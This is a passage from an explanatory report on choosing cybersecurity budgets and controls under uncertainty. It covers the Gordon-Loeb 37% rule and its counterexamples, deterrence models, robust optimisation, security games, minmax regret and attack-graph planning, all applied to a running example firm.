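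Mazzoccoli and Naldi (2020), in *Robustness of Optimal Investment Decisions in Mixed Insurance/Investment Cyber Risk Management*, reached a similar conclusion for a firm that buys insurance as well as controls, where the controls lower its premium. They compared a policy that covers every loss, one with an upper limit, and one with an upper limit and a deductible (a first part of each loss that the firm pays itself). They found that the firm needs an accurate estimate of its vulnerability but can tolerate larger errors in the coefficient for how effective its investment is. In the worked budget above, an error in v has the same effect as an equal percentage error in L, because v and L affect the budget only through their product.

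Mazzoccoli and Naldi's 2020 paper tests uncertainty about a firm's own vulnerability. Their 2021 paper, *Optimal investment in cyber-security under cyber insurance for a multi-branch firm*, is about a headquarters that intruders can also reach through its branches. Its uncertain inputs are the vulnerability of the branches and the chance that a breach there spreads to the headquarters. It concluded that uncertainty about vulnerability has no significant effect on investment, which seems to contradict the 2020 paper. But spending at headquarters does not stop an intruder who comes in through a branch, so it is less surprising that the best budget for headquarters depends only weakly on how vulnerable the branches are.

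"Not significant" is also a little too strong for the paper's own results. Mazzoccoli and Naldi calculated the percentage by which the best budget changes when an input rises by 0.01. With a policy that limits the insurer's payout, the change was always small. With full cover, the best budget fell by about 3% when the chance of a breach spreading rose from 0.90 to 0.91, and they warn that errors in this region could be dangerous. Even so, a change in the best budget measures harm only indirectly, because a firm can miss the best budget by a fair margin and lose very little, as the worked example shows.

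### The 37% rule

A ceiling of 37% appeals to managers because it seems to require only one estimate, the expected loss, vL. The number e comes from a special case in which every extra dollar removes the same share, k, of the remaining expected loss. After spending z dollars, the remaining loss is vL × e^(−kz), and the best budget is ln(k × vL)/k. As a share of vL, this budget is ln(y)/y, where y = k × vL. That share reaches its maximum of 1/e, about 37%, when y = e.

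Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, credit the mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge with independent proofs that the rule holds for every *log-convex* breach function, meaning one where each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining breach probability than the dollar before. This condition is stricter than Gordon and Loeb's original assumption that each extra dollar reduces the breach probability by no larger an amount than the dollar before. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether the rule followed from their assumption alone. Lelarge's work on the model includes *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012).

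Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed breach functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions but make the best budget nearly 50% of the expected loss. Willemson built them from the formula v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete protection. With k just above 2, and both b and the expected loss at about $1 million, the first $100,000 removes 19% of the loss. The fifth $100,000 removes 31% of what remains, so it pays to keep spending until the budget is close to $500,000. Willemson adjusted the far end of the curve so that the breach probability never quite reaches zero, as Gordon and Loeb require.

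When Willemson also dropped a technical condition on the smoothness of the function, the best budget could come arbitrarily close to 100% of the expected loss. An ordinary decision about replacing servers could produce a budget that high. Suppose a firm could eliminate a $1 million expected loss by replacing all its old servers for $950,000, with each replacement removing an equal part of the loss. The firm should then replace them all, spending 95% of the expected loss.

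According to Willemson, the first counterexamples appeared in Hausken's *Returns to information security investment* (2006). They depart further from the original model. In one, spending achieves little at first, then a great deal, then little again. This might happen if a monitoring system is useless until the firm hires people to watch it.

Fixed costs are a more ordinary reason to exceed the ceiling, as Gordon and Loeb pointed out. If the firm in the worked budget had to pay $200,000 for a security team before any other spending had an effect, its best budget would be $416,000, or 42% of the expected loss. This would still be $268,000 a year cheaper than doing nothing. The sign-in package in the running example also exceeds the ceiling, because the firm must buy all of it or none. It costs 40% of the firm's $200,000 expected loss, so a manager who applied the ceiling would reject it, even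 though it saves $20,000 a year. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm cares only about averages, and note that a firm that dislikes risk should spend more.

Gordon, Loeb and a co-author later accepted in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) that the rule does not always hold. Others still apply it as a general limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling their AI agents, and describes spending more as over-insuring. By contrast, *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) also reports Willemson's 50%.

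Whether the rule holds for a firm depends on the shape of its breach function, about which there is little evidence. *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* discusses a Japanese study of email viruses, which found that the second of Gordon and Loeb's families fitted better than the first. The study compared only those two, so another family might fit better still. The ceiling is therefore best used to prompt questions. A manager whose budget exceeds 37% of the expected loss should be able to name the fixed cost, indivisible purchase or aversion to risk that justifies it.

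### An attacker who responds

All these breach functions treat the attacker as a fixed hazard, like the weather. Ebel and Mitra instead model a criminal who works for profit. The defender spends first. The attacker sees how strong the defences are and decides how many attempts to make, each at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If that chance is low enough, even the first attempt isn't worth its cost, so the attacker makes none. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the *price of deterrence*.

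In one of Ebel and Mitra's cases, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker $70,000, and each attempt costs the attacker $3,500. An attempt is therefore worth making only if it has more than about a 5% chance of success. If that chance starts at 50% and the defender spends nothing, the attacker does best by making about four attempts, which together have a 93% chance of success. With Ebel and Mitra's breach function, which comes from Gordon and Loeb's first family, deterring the attacker costs about $73,000. Spending any less leaves the defender worse off, because the attacker keeps trying. Gordon and Loeb's model, given the same vulnerability, loss and breach function, gives a budget of only $12,500.

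Part of this gap arises because v is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A manager who allowed for repeated attempts would put the expected loss at $93,000, but 37% of that is still only $34,000.

The best budget also jumps. As the initial vulnerability, v, approaches 0.65, the cost of deterrence rises to about $95,000, nearly the whole loss. Just beyond that point, deterrence costs more than it saves, and the best budget falls to zero. At still higher vulnerabilities, a moderate budget can become the best choice. A small error in v can therefore change the recommended budget completely in such a model. At the jump, however, the two budgets have the same total cost, so an error there costs little.

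Ebel and Mitra's model also requires estimates of the attacker's gain and cost per attempt, which a firm knows even less about than its own losses. It assumes that the attacker knows the chance of success and wants only money. An error about the attacker's costs can be expensive. If attacks become cheaper, as the NCSC has reported, and the cost per attempt in this example halves to $1,750, the cost of deterrence rises to about $144,000. That is more than the loss itself, so the defender's best choice is to spend nothing. A defender who has already spent $73,000 based on the old figure still faces a 50% chance of a breach, for a total cost of about $123,000, compared with $96,000 for a defender who spent nothing.

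## How can a choice be made when only ranges are known?

Even if a firm cannot estimate an attacker's costs or its own losses to within a factor of four, it may be able to name a lowest and a highest plausible value, as the example firm's staff did. Several methods use such ranges directly and don't require the likelihood of each value within them.

### Interval calculation

*Interval calculation* finds the lowest and highest total cost that the ranges allow. Total cost rises with the chance of an attack, the loss and the remaining fraction, so the lowest total uses the lowest value of each, and the highest total uses the highest value of each. For the sign-in package, the lowest total is $80,000 + 0.20 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $85,000, and the highest is $80,000 + 0.75 × 0.30 × $6 million = $1.43 million.

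| Plan | Lowest total cost a year | Highest total cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25,000 | $1.80 million |
| Sign-in package | $85,000 | $1.43 million |
| Backup package | $160,000 | $1.23 million |

These ranges overlap too much to rank the plans. But two plans' ranges can overlap even if one plan is always cheaper, because both face the same attackers and the same possible loss. Doing nothing costs $1.80 million only if the chance and the loss are both at their highest, and in that case the sign-in package cannot cost $85,000.

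It is therefore better to calculate the range of the difference between two plans, using the same chance and loss for both. Compared with doing nothing, the sign-in package saves between −$73,750 and $1.36 million a year, so at worst the firm wastes most of the package's price. Subtracting one row of the table from another would have given −$1.41 million to $1.72 million, which makes the purchase look far riskier than it is. Even this method doesn't show which of the two packages is better, since the sign-in package could be $790,000 a year cheaper than the backups or $560,000 more expensive. To choose between them, the firm needs a decision rule as well as the ranges.

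### The worst-case rule

Under the *worst-case rule*, the firm chooses the plan with the lowest expected total cost in the worst case. For the example firm this is the backup package, at $1.23 million. The rule needs no probabilities, and it gives the finance director a ceiling on expected cost that is valid as long as the ranges are correct. In a year with an attack, however, the firm could lose $3.6 million with the backups and $6 million with the sign-in package.

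The usual objection is that the rule assumes every parameter goes wrong at once. It also ignores the best estimates, under which the backups cost $70,000 a year more than the sign-in package, although they cost $200,000 less in the worst case. If these were the only two possible cases, the worst case would need a probability above about 26% for the backups to be cheaper on average. The staff would probably put its probability well below that, because it requires every parameter to be at the extreme top of its range.

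A choice that is good on average may be unacceptable in certain circumstances. *A Robust Approach for Mitigating Risks in Cyber Supply Chains* (Zheng and Albert, 2019) starts from this problem and studies which security measures to buy for the supply chains behind US federal computer systems. Its alternatives include the worst-case rule, a rule that limits the largest regret, and a milder rule that averages the results over a chosen share of the worst cases. The milder rule needs probabilities, which the example firm doesn't have.

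### Limiting what can go wrong together

*Robust optimisation* keeps the worst-case rule but lets the analyst decide which cases count. The analyst first chooses an *uncertainty set*, U, the collection of parameter values against which the plan should be protected. The best plan, x, is then the one that solves

minimise over x [ maximum over u in U of cost(x, u) ]

*Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026) describes this kind of choice as a contest in which the decision maker picks a plan and an adversary then picks the worst values for it from the set of possible values. The adversary is a mathematical device and does not represent the criminals. This approach differs from sensitivity analysis, which takes a finished plan and measures how its cost responds to small changes in the inputs.

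The simplest uncertainty set is a *box*, in which each parameter can take any value in its range regardless of the others. The worst-case rule above used a box. An *ellipsoid* rounds off the corners of the box, where several parameters are extreme together. For the example firm, we can measure how far each parameter is from its best estimate, as a fraction of the distance to its highest value, and require the squares of these fractions to add up to no more than 1. One parameter can then reach its highest value only if the others stay at their best estimates.

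For the sign-in package, the total cost within this ellipsoid is highest when the chance and the loss are two thirds of the way up their ranges and the remaining fraction is one third of the way up its range. This worst-case cost is $715,000, compared with $742,000 for the backups and $1.17 million for doing nothing, so the sign-in package is the best choice by this measure.

Bertsimas and Sim proposed a third shape, the *budget* set, in papers published in 2003 and 2004. The analyst chooses a number, Γ (gamma), and the adversary may move at most Γ parameters to their worst values. "Budget" here refers to this limit, not to the firm's spending. Each plan has only three uncertain parameters, so the firm can try every allowed combination and take the costliest as the plan's worst case.

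| Parameters at their worst | Nothing | Sign-in package | Backup package |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
| One | $600,000 | $380,000 | $450,000 |
| Two | $1.80 million | $980,000 | $1.05 million |
| Three | $1.80 million | $1.43 million | $1.23 million |

The sign-in package is the best choice unless all three parameters take their worst values. At worst, the chance of attack and the loss are each three times their best estimates, while the remaining fraction is only 1.5 times its best estimate for the sign-in package and 1.2 times for the backups. The adversary does the most damage by changing the chance and the loss first, so the packages' effectiveness changes only in the last row. In that row, the sign-in package would still beat the backups if its remaining fraction were below about 0.64. The firm's choice therefore depends on whether the sign-in package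 would also work badly if attacks turned out to be both frequent and costly.

Trying every combination is necessary because the original method is for linear problems, in which each uncertain number adds its own separate amount to the total. Goerigk and Khosravi (2023) explain in *Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty* that, for linear problems, the adversary sorts the possible increases and takes the Γ largest. If Γ is a whole number, allowing the adversary to move parameters part of the way also makes no difference.

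Partial moves do matter in the example firm's formula, because it multiplies its parameters. With Γ = 1 and no package, moving both the chance and the loss halfway up, to 0.20 and $4 million, gives an expected loss of $800,000, while moving only one of them all the way up gives $600,000. The sign-in package is still the best choice, at $480,000 against $550,000, but partial moves could change the choice for a firm whose options are closer.

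### How large a set to choose

Budget sets and ellipsoids are most useful when there are many parameters. Suppose a company has 100 offices and estimates the expected loss at each as $10,000 a year, give or take $5,000. Its best estimate of the total is $1 million. A box allows every office to have its highest loss at once, so the worst case is $1.5 million. A budget set that allows at most 30 offices to have their highest loss gives a worst case of $1.15 million.

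*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) gives a bound on the chance that the true total exceeds the protected figure. If the errors are independent and symmetric, so that an overestimate is as likely as an underestimate of the same size, this chance is at most e^(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain parameters. With Γ = 30 and n = 100, the bound is about 1.1%. An ellipsoid with a radius of 3 gives the same $1.15 million and the same 1.1%. The company can therefore plan for $350,000 less than the box requires, with only a small risk that the true total is higher than planned.

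The guarantee is of little use to the example firm. With Γ = 2 and three parameters, the bound would be 51%. The firm's formula is also not linear, and its ranges are not symmetric. The firm therefore has to pick Γ by judgement.

Larger organisations have had little more guidance. Fairbrother and colleagues observe that after more than 20 years of research on budget sets, researchers still largely do not know how to construct one from data in a principled way. They start from a list of past observations, each giving a value for every uncertain cost, and look for a budget set that resembles the list. They measure the resemblance by calculating how far they would have to scale up the observations to cover the set, and vice versa.

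In their illustration, these two factors are 1.18 and 1.32, which multiply to 1.56. Over the recorded observations, the worst cost of the plan chosen with the budget set is therefore at most 1.56 times the lowest worst cost that any plan could achieve. This could help an insurer or a company with years of records from many offices, but a firm that has never suffered a serious attack has no list of observations to start from.

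The shape of the set also affects how much bad data harms a plan. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this with 300 months of past returns on ten assets, comparing robust portfolios with portfolios from an exact method that treats the historical distribution as true. With accurate data, the exact method lowered the chance of losing money by at most 2–3% compared with the ellipsoid, while the budget set tended to be overcautious. They then altered each past return at random by up to 2%. At every level of expected return they tried, at least one robust portfolio now beat the exact one, and the budget set's results hardly changed. This was a single random trial, although they call its results typical. Errors in cyber security data are also much larger than 2%, so a method that needs the exact distribution would probably do worse there.

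### Parameters that move together

A box contains every combination of values, even those that could not occur together. Taking account of dependence between parameters can therefore lower the maximum calculated from a box, but never raise it. Suppose opportunists attack often but do limited damage, while the costliest attacks are rare and come from a few specialists. The staff might then conclude that the expected loss with no package could not exceed $600,000, because a chance of 0.30 goes with a loss of at most $2 million, and a loss of $6 million has a chance of at most 0.10. The worst cost falls to $530,000 for the sign-in package and $510,000 for the backups. The backups are still the better choice under the worst-case rule, but only by $20,000.

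A budget set or an ellipsoid can make a plan look safer than it is when the parameters are dependent. These sets leave out the corners of the box because joint extremes seem unlikely, but such extremes are more likely if the parameters tend to rise together. A capable criminal group might attack more often, do more damage and know how to get around a second sign-in step. In the company with 100 offices, one new attack method could raise the expected loss at every office at once. The total might then reach $1.5 million, and the 1.1% guarantee would no longer apply because the errors would not be independent. The rise in attacks in autumn 2026 seems to have been a common shock of this sort.

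An analyst can build dependence into an ellipsoid by tilting it. Bertsimas and colleagues give the general form as

(u − û)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − û) ≤ γ²

Here u is the list of parameter values, û is the list of best estimates, and γ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each parameter varies and how strongly each pair moves together. Correlation, the usual measure of how two parameters move together, runs from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (both rise together).

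For doing nothing, where only the chance and the loss are uncertain, the tilt changes the worst case a great deal.

| Correlation between chance and loss | Highest expected loss in the ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | $533,000 |
| 0 | $1.17 million |
| 0.8 | $1.68 million |

If all the parameters were perfectly correlated, the ellipsoid would collapse into a line that ends at the worst corner of the box, and the backups would again be the best choice. The investor in the earlier test could calculate correlations from 300 months of returns, but the example firm would have to guess them. It may do better to ask its staff whether the attackers most likely to defeat the sign-in package are also those who would attack most often and do the most damage.

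### Prevention or containment

In *Socially optimal IT investment for cybersecurity*, Paul and Wang (2019) applied ellipsoids to a similar choice because ellipsoids need neither exact estimates nor a probability distribution. Their model divides money between prevention, which stops attacks from succeeding, and detection and containment, which limit the damage from those that do. It minimises *social cost*, which includes costs to others as well as to the firm. It also counts the losses that users of a service suffer as time passes during an attack.

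Paul and Wang first ran 25 deterministic scenarios on a case study. The results strongly favored prevention at first, but shifted to detection and containment when they relaxed the limit on spending. A likely reason is that the first dollars spent on prevention stop the easiest attacks, after which it is more worthwhile to spend on limiting the damage from the rest. They then ran 54 robust tests with three sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty about how well prevention works had the largest effect on both social cost and the best mix of safeguards.

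In the Gordon-Loeb model, errors in estimating effectiveness barely changed the total budget, but Paul and Wang's result also concerns what to buy. The running example is consistent with their result, since the sign-in package is a form of prevention and the choice between it and the backups depends on whether its remaining fraction could exceed 0.64.

Paul and Wang conclude that relying on prevention is a serious flaw in current practice. Their deterministic results support this mainly for organisations with money to spare, since prevention did better in the model when the budget was tight. The evidence is also limited to one case study, and a firm that ignores its users' losses might find a different mix cheapest.

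*Decision Support Model for Cybersecurity Risk Planning* (2019) separates detection from containment and uses probabilities instead of an uncertainty set. In its model, firms pay for prevention and detection before they know what the attacker will do, and for containment afterwards. The firms prioritized detection over containment in their budgets. A manager who accepts Paul and Wang's case for moving money away from prevention might therefore consider detection tools first.

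### An attacker whose aims are uncertain

So far, the uncertain parameters have been fixed numbers that the firm does not know. But an attacker may study the defences and pick the best target, so the firm must predict that choice. In models called *security games*, a defender randomly allocates limited resources among several targets, and an attacker who knows how likely each target is to be defended strikes the one with the highest expected gain. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and Coast Guard have used such models to assign marshals to flights and plan patrols.

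The standard version requires the defender to know exactly what each target is worth to the attacker. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, assume instead that the defender knows only a range for each value. In an invented example of their method, a security team can watch only one of three systems at a time, and any attack on the watched system fails.

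| System | Firm's loss from a successful attack | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | $1 million | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| Payroll | $600,000 | $40,000 to $80,000 |
| Website | $500,000 | $5,000 to $10,000 |

Suppose the team watches the database 62.5% of the time, payroll 37.5% of the time and the website never. The attacker's expected gain is then $18,750 to $37,500 from the database, $25,000 to $50,000 from payroll and $5,000 to $10,000 from the website. An attacker who wants money will never choose the website, because its highest expected gain is below payroll's lowest. The database and payroll could each be the best target, depending on the true values. Kiekintveld and colleagues call such targets the *potential attack set*, and the defender needs to consider only the worst loss within it. Here the expected loss is $375,000 for either target, and no other division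 of the team's time guarantees a lower figure.

If the team knew nothing about the attacker's aims, it would also have to guard the website, and the lowest expected loss it could guarantee would be $429,000. Even rough ranges are therefore worth $54,000 per attack. Treating the midpoints of the ranges as exact is riskier. The best plan would then be to watch the database 56% of the time and payroll 44%, on the assumption that the attacker will choose payroll, for an expected loss of $333,000. But this plan makes the two targets equally attractive at the midpoints, so if the database is worth slightly more to the attacker than the firm assumed, the attacker will choose it instead and the expected loss will be $444,000.

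With many targets, there are far too many possible attack sets to check one by one. Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithm tries a result for the defender and calculates the least coverage that would guarantee it. It then tries a higher result if the defender has enough resources for that coverage, and a lower one if not. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact method needed for 300.

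The researchers also tested the approach on randomly generated games in which the attacker's values followed known probability distributions. A method that replaced each distribution with its mean did poorly in every case. The interval method did best when all values in a range were equally likely, and slightly worse than a slower simulation method when the values followed a bell curve. These results slightly overstate the interval method's performance, because they tried eight interval widths in each setting and reported the best. In separate tests, the protection left the defender slightly worse off when the attacker's values were exactly as first assumed.

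An interval game still assumes that the attacker calculates correctly and that the team carries out its plan. *Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, 2014) combines ranges for the attacker's values with errors in how the defender carries out the plan and in how the attacker sees the defences. It also allows for an attacker who is more likely to choose a better target but sometimes picks a worse one. Such an attacker could strike the unwatched website as often as either of the other systems, and the expected loss from the team's plan could then reach $417,000 instead of $375,000. A vandal who cared only about taking the website down would cause a loss of $500,000 every time.

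## How can one plan be chosen for many scenarios?

A *scenario* assigns a value to every uncertain parameter. A firm can write down many scenarios, work out what each plan would cost in each one, and look for a plan that does nearly as well in every scenario as the best plan for that scenario.

For the example firm, a scenario needs four numbers: the chance of an attack, the loss, and the remaining fraction for each of the two packages. Both fractions are needed even though the firm will buy at most one package, because comparing plans requires knowing what the other package would have achieved. The scenario must also be the same for every plan. If the staff imagined weaker attackers when assessing their favourite package, the comparison would be biased in its favour.

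### Writing and sampling scenarios

Kasperski and Zieliński, in *Robust discrete optimization under discrete and interval uncertainty*, consider a written list of scenarios appropriate when one event would change many parameters together, and independent ranges appropriate when each parameter varies separately. A new type of attacker would change many parameters together. The example firm's staff might write these three scenarios.

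| Scenario | Chance of attack | Loss | Remaining fraction, sign-in | Remaining fraction, backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 0.10 | $2 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | 0.30 | $500,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Specialists | 0.10 | $6 million | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The opportunists and specialists are the same as in the earlier example of parameters that move together, but they now also differ in skill. Opportunists seldom get past a second sign-in step, while specialists often do.

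Alternatively, a computer can draw the scenarios. Zhang and Malacaria give each control a range for its remaining fraction, then draw 500 scenarios at random, each with one value from every range. This saves effort and includes combinations that staff might overlook, but a sample is likely to miss the extremes. If every value in the example firm's ranges were equally likely, only about one draw in 200,000 would produce a regret within 10% of the largest possible for the sign-in package.

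Kasperski and Zieliński note that when a plan's cost is a sum of independent items, its regret is always largest at an *extreme scenario*, in which every parameter is at its minimum or maximum. This also holds for the example firm's formula, so the firm can find the largest regrets exactly by checking 16 combinations. With 37 uncertain parameters there would be 137 billion combinations, which is why larger models use samples.

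### Regret as a difference and as a ratio

Regret, used earlier to measure the cost of a wrong budget, can be a difference or a ratio, with both costs taken from the same scenario:

difference regret = cost of the plan − cost of the best plan

ratio regret = cost of the plan / cost of the best plan

The best plan for a scenario has a difference regret of zero and a ratio regret of 1. The *minmax regret* rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest. This table gives each plan's total cost in the three written scenarios, with its difference regret in brackets.

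| Scenario | Nothing | Sign-in package | Backup package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | $200,000 ($20,000) | $180,000 ($0) | $250,000 ($70,000) |
| Opportunists | $150,000 ($40,000) | $110,000 ($0) | $225,000 ($115,000) |
| Specialists | $600,000 ($150,000) | $530,000 ($80,000) | $450,000 ($0) |
| Largest regret | $150,000 | $80,000 | $115,000 |

The minmax regret rule chooses the sign-in package. The worst-case rule would choose the backups, because every plan costs most against the specialists and the backups are the cheapest plan against them. The worst-case rule does not count the $115,000 that the backups waste against opportunists.

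A short list makes the result sensitive to each entry. If the staff raise the specialists' chance of attack from 0.10 to 0.13, the sign-in package's largest regret rises to $125,000 and the rule selects the backups instead.

Using the full ranges instead of the list gives much larger regrets.

| Plan | Largest difference regret | Largest ratio regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.36 million | 4.1 |
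| Sign-in package | $560,000 | 4.0 |
| Backup package | $790,000 | 6.6 |

The sign-in package again has the smallest regret by either measure, while the backups are the choice under the worst-case rule for these ranges too. All three plans have their largest difference regret when attacks are both frequent and costly. For the backups, this happens when they work badly and the sign-in package would have worked very well. The backups then cost $1.23 million, and the sign-in package would have cost $440,000. The worst-case rule leaves out this missed saving because it uses only each plan's worst result.

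The ratios give a different result. The sign-in package's largest ratio occurs in the mildest case, where the package costs $98,750 and doing nothing would have cost $25,000. By this measure, wasting $73,750 is almost as bad as losing $1.36 million by buying nothing. A firm that counts every dollar equally should therefore use differences rather than ratios.

Both versions use only the ends of the ranges, not the staff's best estimates. Unlike the worst-case rule, they depend on the optimistic ends too. If the sign-in package's lowest remaining fraction were 0.35 instead of 0.20, the backups' largest difference regret would drop to $520,000 and the difference version would choose the backups.

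Another weakness, which Kasperski and Zieliński point out, is that adding an option can change the choice among the others. Suppose a supplier offers the example firm a monitoring service for $150,000 a year that would cut the attack probability to between 0.25 and 0.80 of its current level. The service's largest regret is $1.15 million, so the firm rejects it under this rule. But the service could also do much better than the sign-in package, which raises the package's largest regret to $830,000. The backups' largest regret is still $790,000, so the firm now chooses them. A manager using this rule should settle which options are realistic before calculating regrets, since a supplier could influence the result with an offer that nobody accepts.

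### Choosing controls on an attack graph

The running example gives each package one remaining fraction for the whole attack. In a larger organisation, each control affects only some of the steps in an intrusion. An *attack graph* shows these steps as links between nodes, which are the positions an intruder can hold, such as control of a workstation. Each step has a probability of success.

In one of Zhang and Malacaria's examples, an outsider wants to reach a database. The outsider can attack it directly, or take over a router or a workstation first and attack from there. Every unprotected step is certain to succeed. The firm can afford two of four controls, c1 to c4, with remaining fractions of 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Where several controls protect a step, the model multiplies their remaining fractions.

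The best plan is c1 and c3. It leaves the direct route with a 0.2 chance of success, the route through the router with 0.4, the route through the workstation with 0.4, and the route through both with 0.032. Zhang and Malacaria assume that the attacker knows the defences and takes the best route, so the risk of this plan is 0.4:

risk of a plan = highest value, over all routes, of the product of the success probabilities of the steps

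A control's position can matter more than its strength. The plan leaves out c4, the strongest control, because the firm must buy c3, the only control on the direct route, and adding c4 as well would leave the route through the router unprotected.

This definition of risk counts only the attacker's best route. A network with ten routes that each have a 0.4 chance of success has the same risk as a network with one such route, although an intruder who could try them in turn would be much more likely to get into the network with ten.

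Checking every plan is easy with four controls but impractical with dozens. Zhang and Malacaria use a faster method from a 2019 paper by Khouzani, Liu and Malacaria, which starts by giving each step a "length" equal to minus the natural logarithm of its success probability. A step that is certain to succeed has length 0, and a step with a 0.4 chance has length 0.916. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a route's length is the sum of its steps' lengths. The route with a 0.032 chance has three steps with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so its length is 0.916 + 0.916 + 1.609 = 3.44. The attacker's best route is the shortest one, so the firm buys controls to make the shortest route as long as possible.

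The firm's problem is hard to solve because it still contains the attacker's problem, which is to find the shortest route under each plan the firm considers. The method describes a route with one variable for each step, equal to 1 if the attacker takes the step and 0 if not, and requires the attacker to leave every intermediate point that the route enters. Allowing fractions between 0 and 1 doesn't change the best value, so the attacker's problem can be written as a *linear programme*, which computers solve quickly. Every linear programme has a *dual*, a second problem with the same best value. The attacker's problem minimises the length of the route, so its dual is a maximisation.

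Here the dual assigns each point v a distance d(v) from the attacker's start. The firm can then solve a single problem:

maximise d(target)

subject to d(start) = 0, and d(v) ≤ d(u) + length of the step, for every step from u to v

One can picture the steps as strings tied together at the points. If somebody holds the start and pulls the target away, the target stops when the strings on the shortest route are tight. Buying a control lengthens the strings that the control protects. The firm wants to maximise the distance between the start and the target, and the dual problem maximises the same distance, so the two problems combine into one.

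The problem is a *mixed-integer linear programme*, because buying each control is a yes-or-no choice and everything else is linear. Standard software can solve it for a graph of 20,000 points and 37 controls in less than four minutes.

### Adding uncertainty to the graph

To apply minmax regret, Zhang and Malacaria first find the lowest achievable risk in each scenario. They then solve one large problem in which each scenario has its own distances but all scenarios share the same purchases. They use ratio regret, which keeps the problem linear because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference. Adding scenarios slows the method down, and with 100 scenarios, a graph of 1,000 points took a median of 10 minutes to solve.

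Their example with four controls shows how the choice of plan can stay the same despite a good deal of uncertainty. Two routes lead to the target, each with two steps. Controls c1 and c3 are available on one route and c2 and c4 on the other, and the firm can buy two controls. The mid-points of the remaining fractions are 0.4 for c1 and c4, and 0.3 for c2 and c3, so the best plan at the mid-points is to buy c2 and c3, with a risk of 0.3.

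With 10% uncertainty, c2 and c3 are never above 0.33 and c1 and c4 are never below 0.36, so the plan of c2 and c3 is best in every scenario and its regret is 1. With 50% uncertainty, c2 and c3 range from 0.15 to 0.45, and c1 and c4 from 0.20 to 0.60. In the least favourable scenario, the plan leaves a risk of 0.45 when c1 and c4 would have left 0.20, a regret of 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. The rule still selects c2 and c3, because any plan that includes c1 or c4 could leave a risk of 0.60 when 0.15 was possible, a regret of 4.

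All of this assumes that the controls work independently. If two controls overlap, the analyst can add the pair to the menu as a third item, with its own remaining fraction, and forbid buying it alongside either control, but somebody still has to estimate that fraction. Malacaria and Zhang (2026) stress in *Structured but Fragile* that a plan from such a model is optimal only within the model, since nobody can observe the true effectiveness of the controls.

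### The min-product rule

With minmax regret, one scenario out of 500 can determine which plan is chosen. Zhang and Malacaria propose a less pessimistic rule, *min-product*, which multiplies each plan's risks across all the scenarios and chooses the plan with the smallest product. This is the same as minimising the average logarithm of the risk, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

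Min-product also minimises the product of the ratio regrets. Each ratio regret is a plan's risk divided by the lowest achievable risk in that scenario. That lowest risk doesn't depend on the plan, so the division changes every plan's product by the same factor. Min-product therefore averages regret on a logarithmic scale, whereas minmax regret takes the maximum.

The product of the risks is less sensitive to high risks than the mean is, although Zhang and Malacaria argue that it is more sensitive and so gives priority to the scenarios that matter most for security. Suppose one plan leaves risks of 0.9 and 0.05 in two scenarios, and another leaves 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.045 and 0.05, so the rule chooses the first plan, even though its mean risk is 0.475 against 0.30 and it leaves the firm almost defenceless in one scenario. Halving a risk of 0.1 reduces the product by the same proportion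 as halving a risk of 0.9, so a reduction of one percentage point counts about 18 times as much at 0.05 as at 0.9.

The same thing can happen in the running example if the firm applies the rule to its total costs. If the specialists' chance of attack is 0.30 instead of 0.10, the sign-in package costs $1.43 million against them and the backups cost $1.05 million. Over the three written scenarios, the backups have a lower mean cost ($508,000 against $573,000) and a lower maximum regret. But the product of the costs is less than half as large for the sign-in package, because the package costs less in the two mild scenarios. A firm using min-product would therefore choose the sign-in package, which is the wrong choice if the firm considers the scenarios equally likely and counts every dollar equally.

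There are better reasons to use min-product. Zhang and Malacaria report that minimising the mean risk requires a type of optimisation that is too hard for graphs of this size, and that min-product plans had low average risks in their simulations. Minimising the product may approximate minimising the mean well when no plan has a very high risk in any scenario. A firm that uses min-product should separately check the chosen plan's highest risk across the scenarios.

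### Mutually exclusive products

Zhang and Malacaria also extended their model to a household choosing one of three bundles of smart lamps and thermostats, each with its own attack graph and controls. In the model, each bundle has a free control that blocks its graph completely. The household must use exactly two of these free controls, and it buys the bundle whose graph is left unblocked.

They abandoned regret for this problem because it might require comparing a plan for one bundle with the best plan for another. They consider such a ratio meaningless because the household cannot own both. Suppose that, in some scenario, the best controls for the first bundle leave a risk of 0.10, while the second bundle could have had a risk of 0.02. The first bundle's regret is 5, although no change to its controls would have lowered its risk. Regret would therefore combine the effect of poorly chosen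 controls with the difference between products.

This is a good reason not to judge the controls by such a ratio, but regret can still help to choose between products. The example firm's two packages are also mutually exclusive, and their regrets make sense because total cost puts both on the same scale. Regret fails when the score leaves out important differences between the options. The household's risk score leaves out each bundle's price and usefulness, so a bundle with a lower risk would not necessarily have been a better purchase. Min-product has the same limitation because it ranks the bundles by the same risks.

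### The mid-point shortcut

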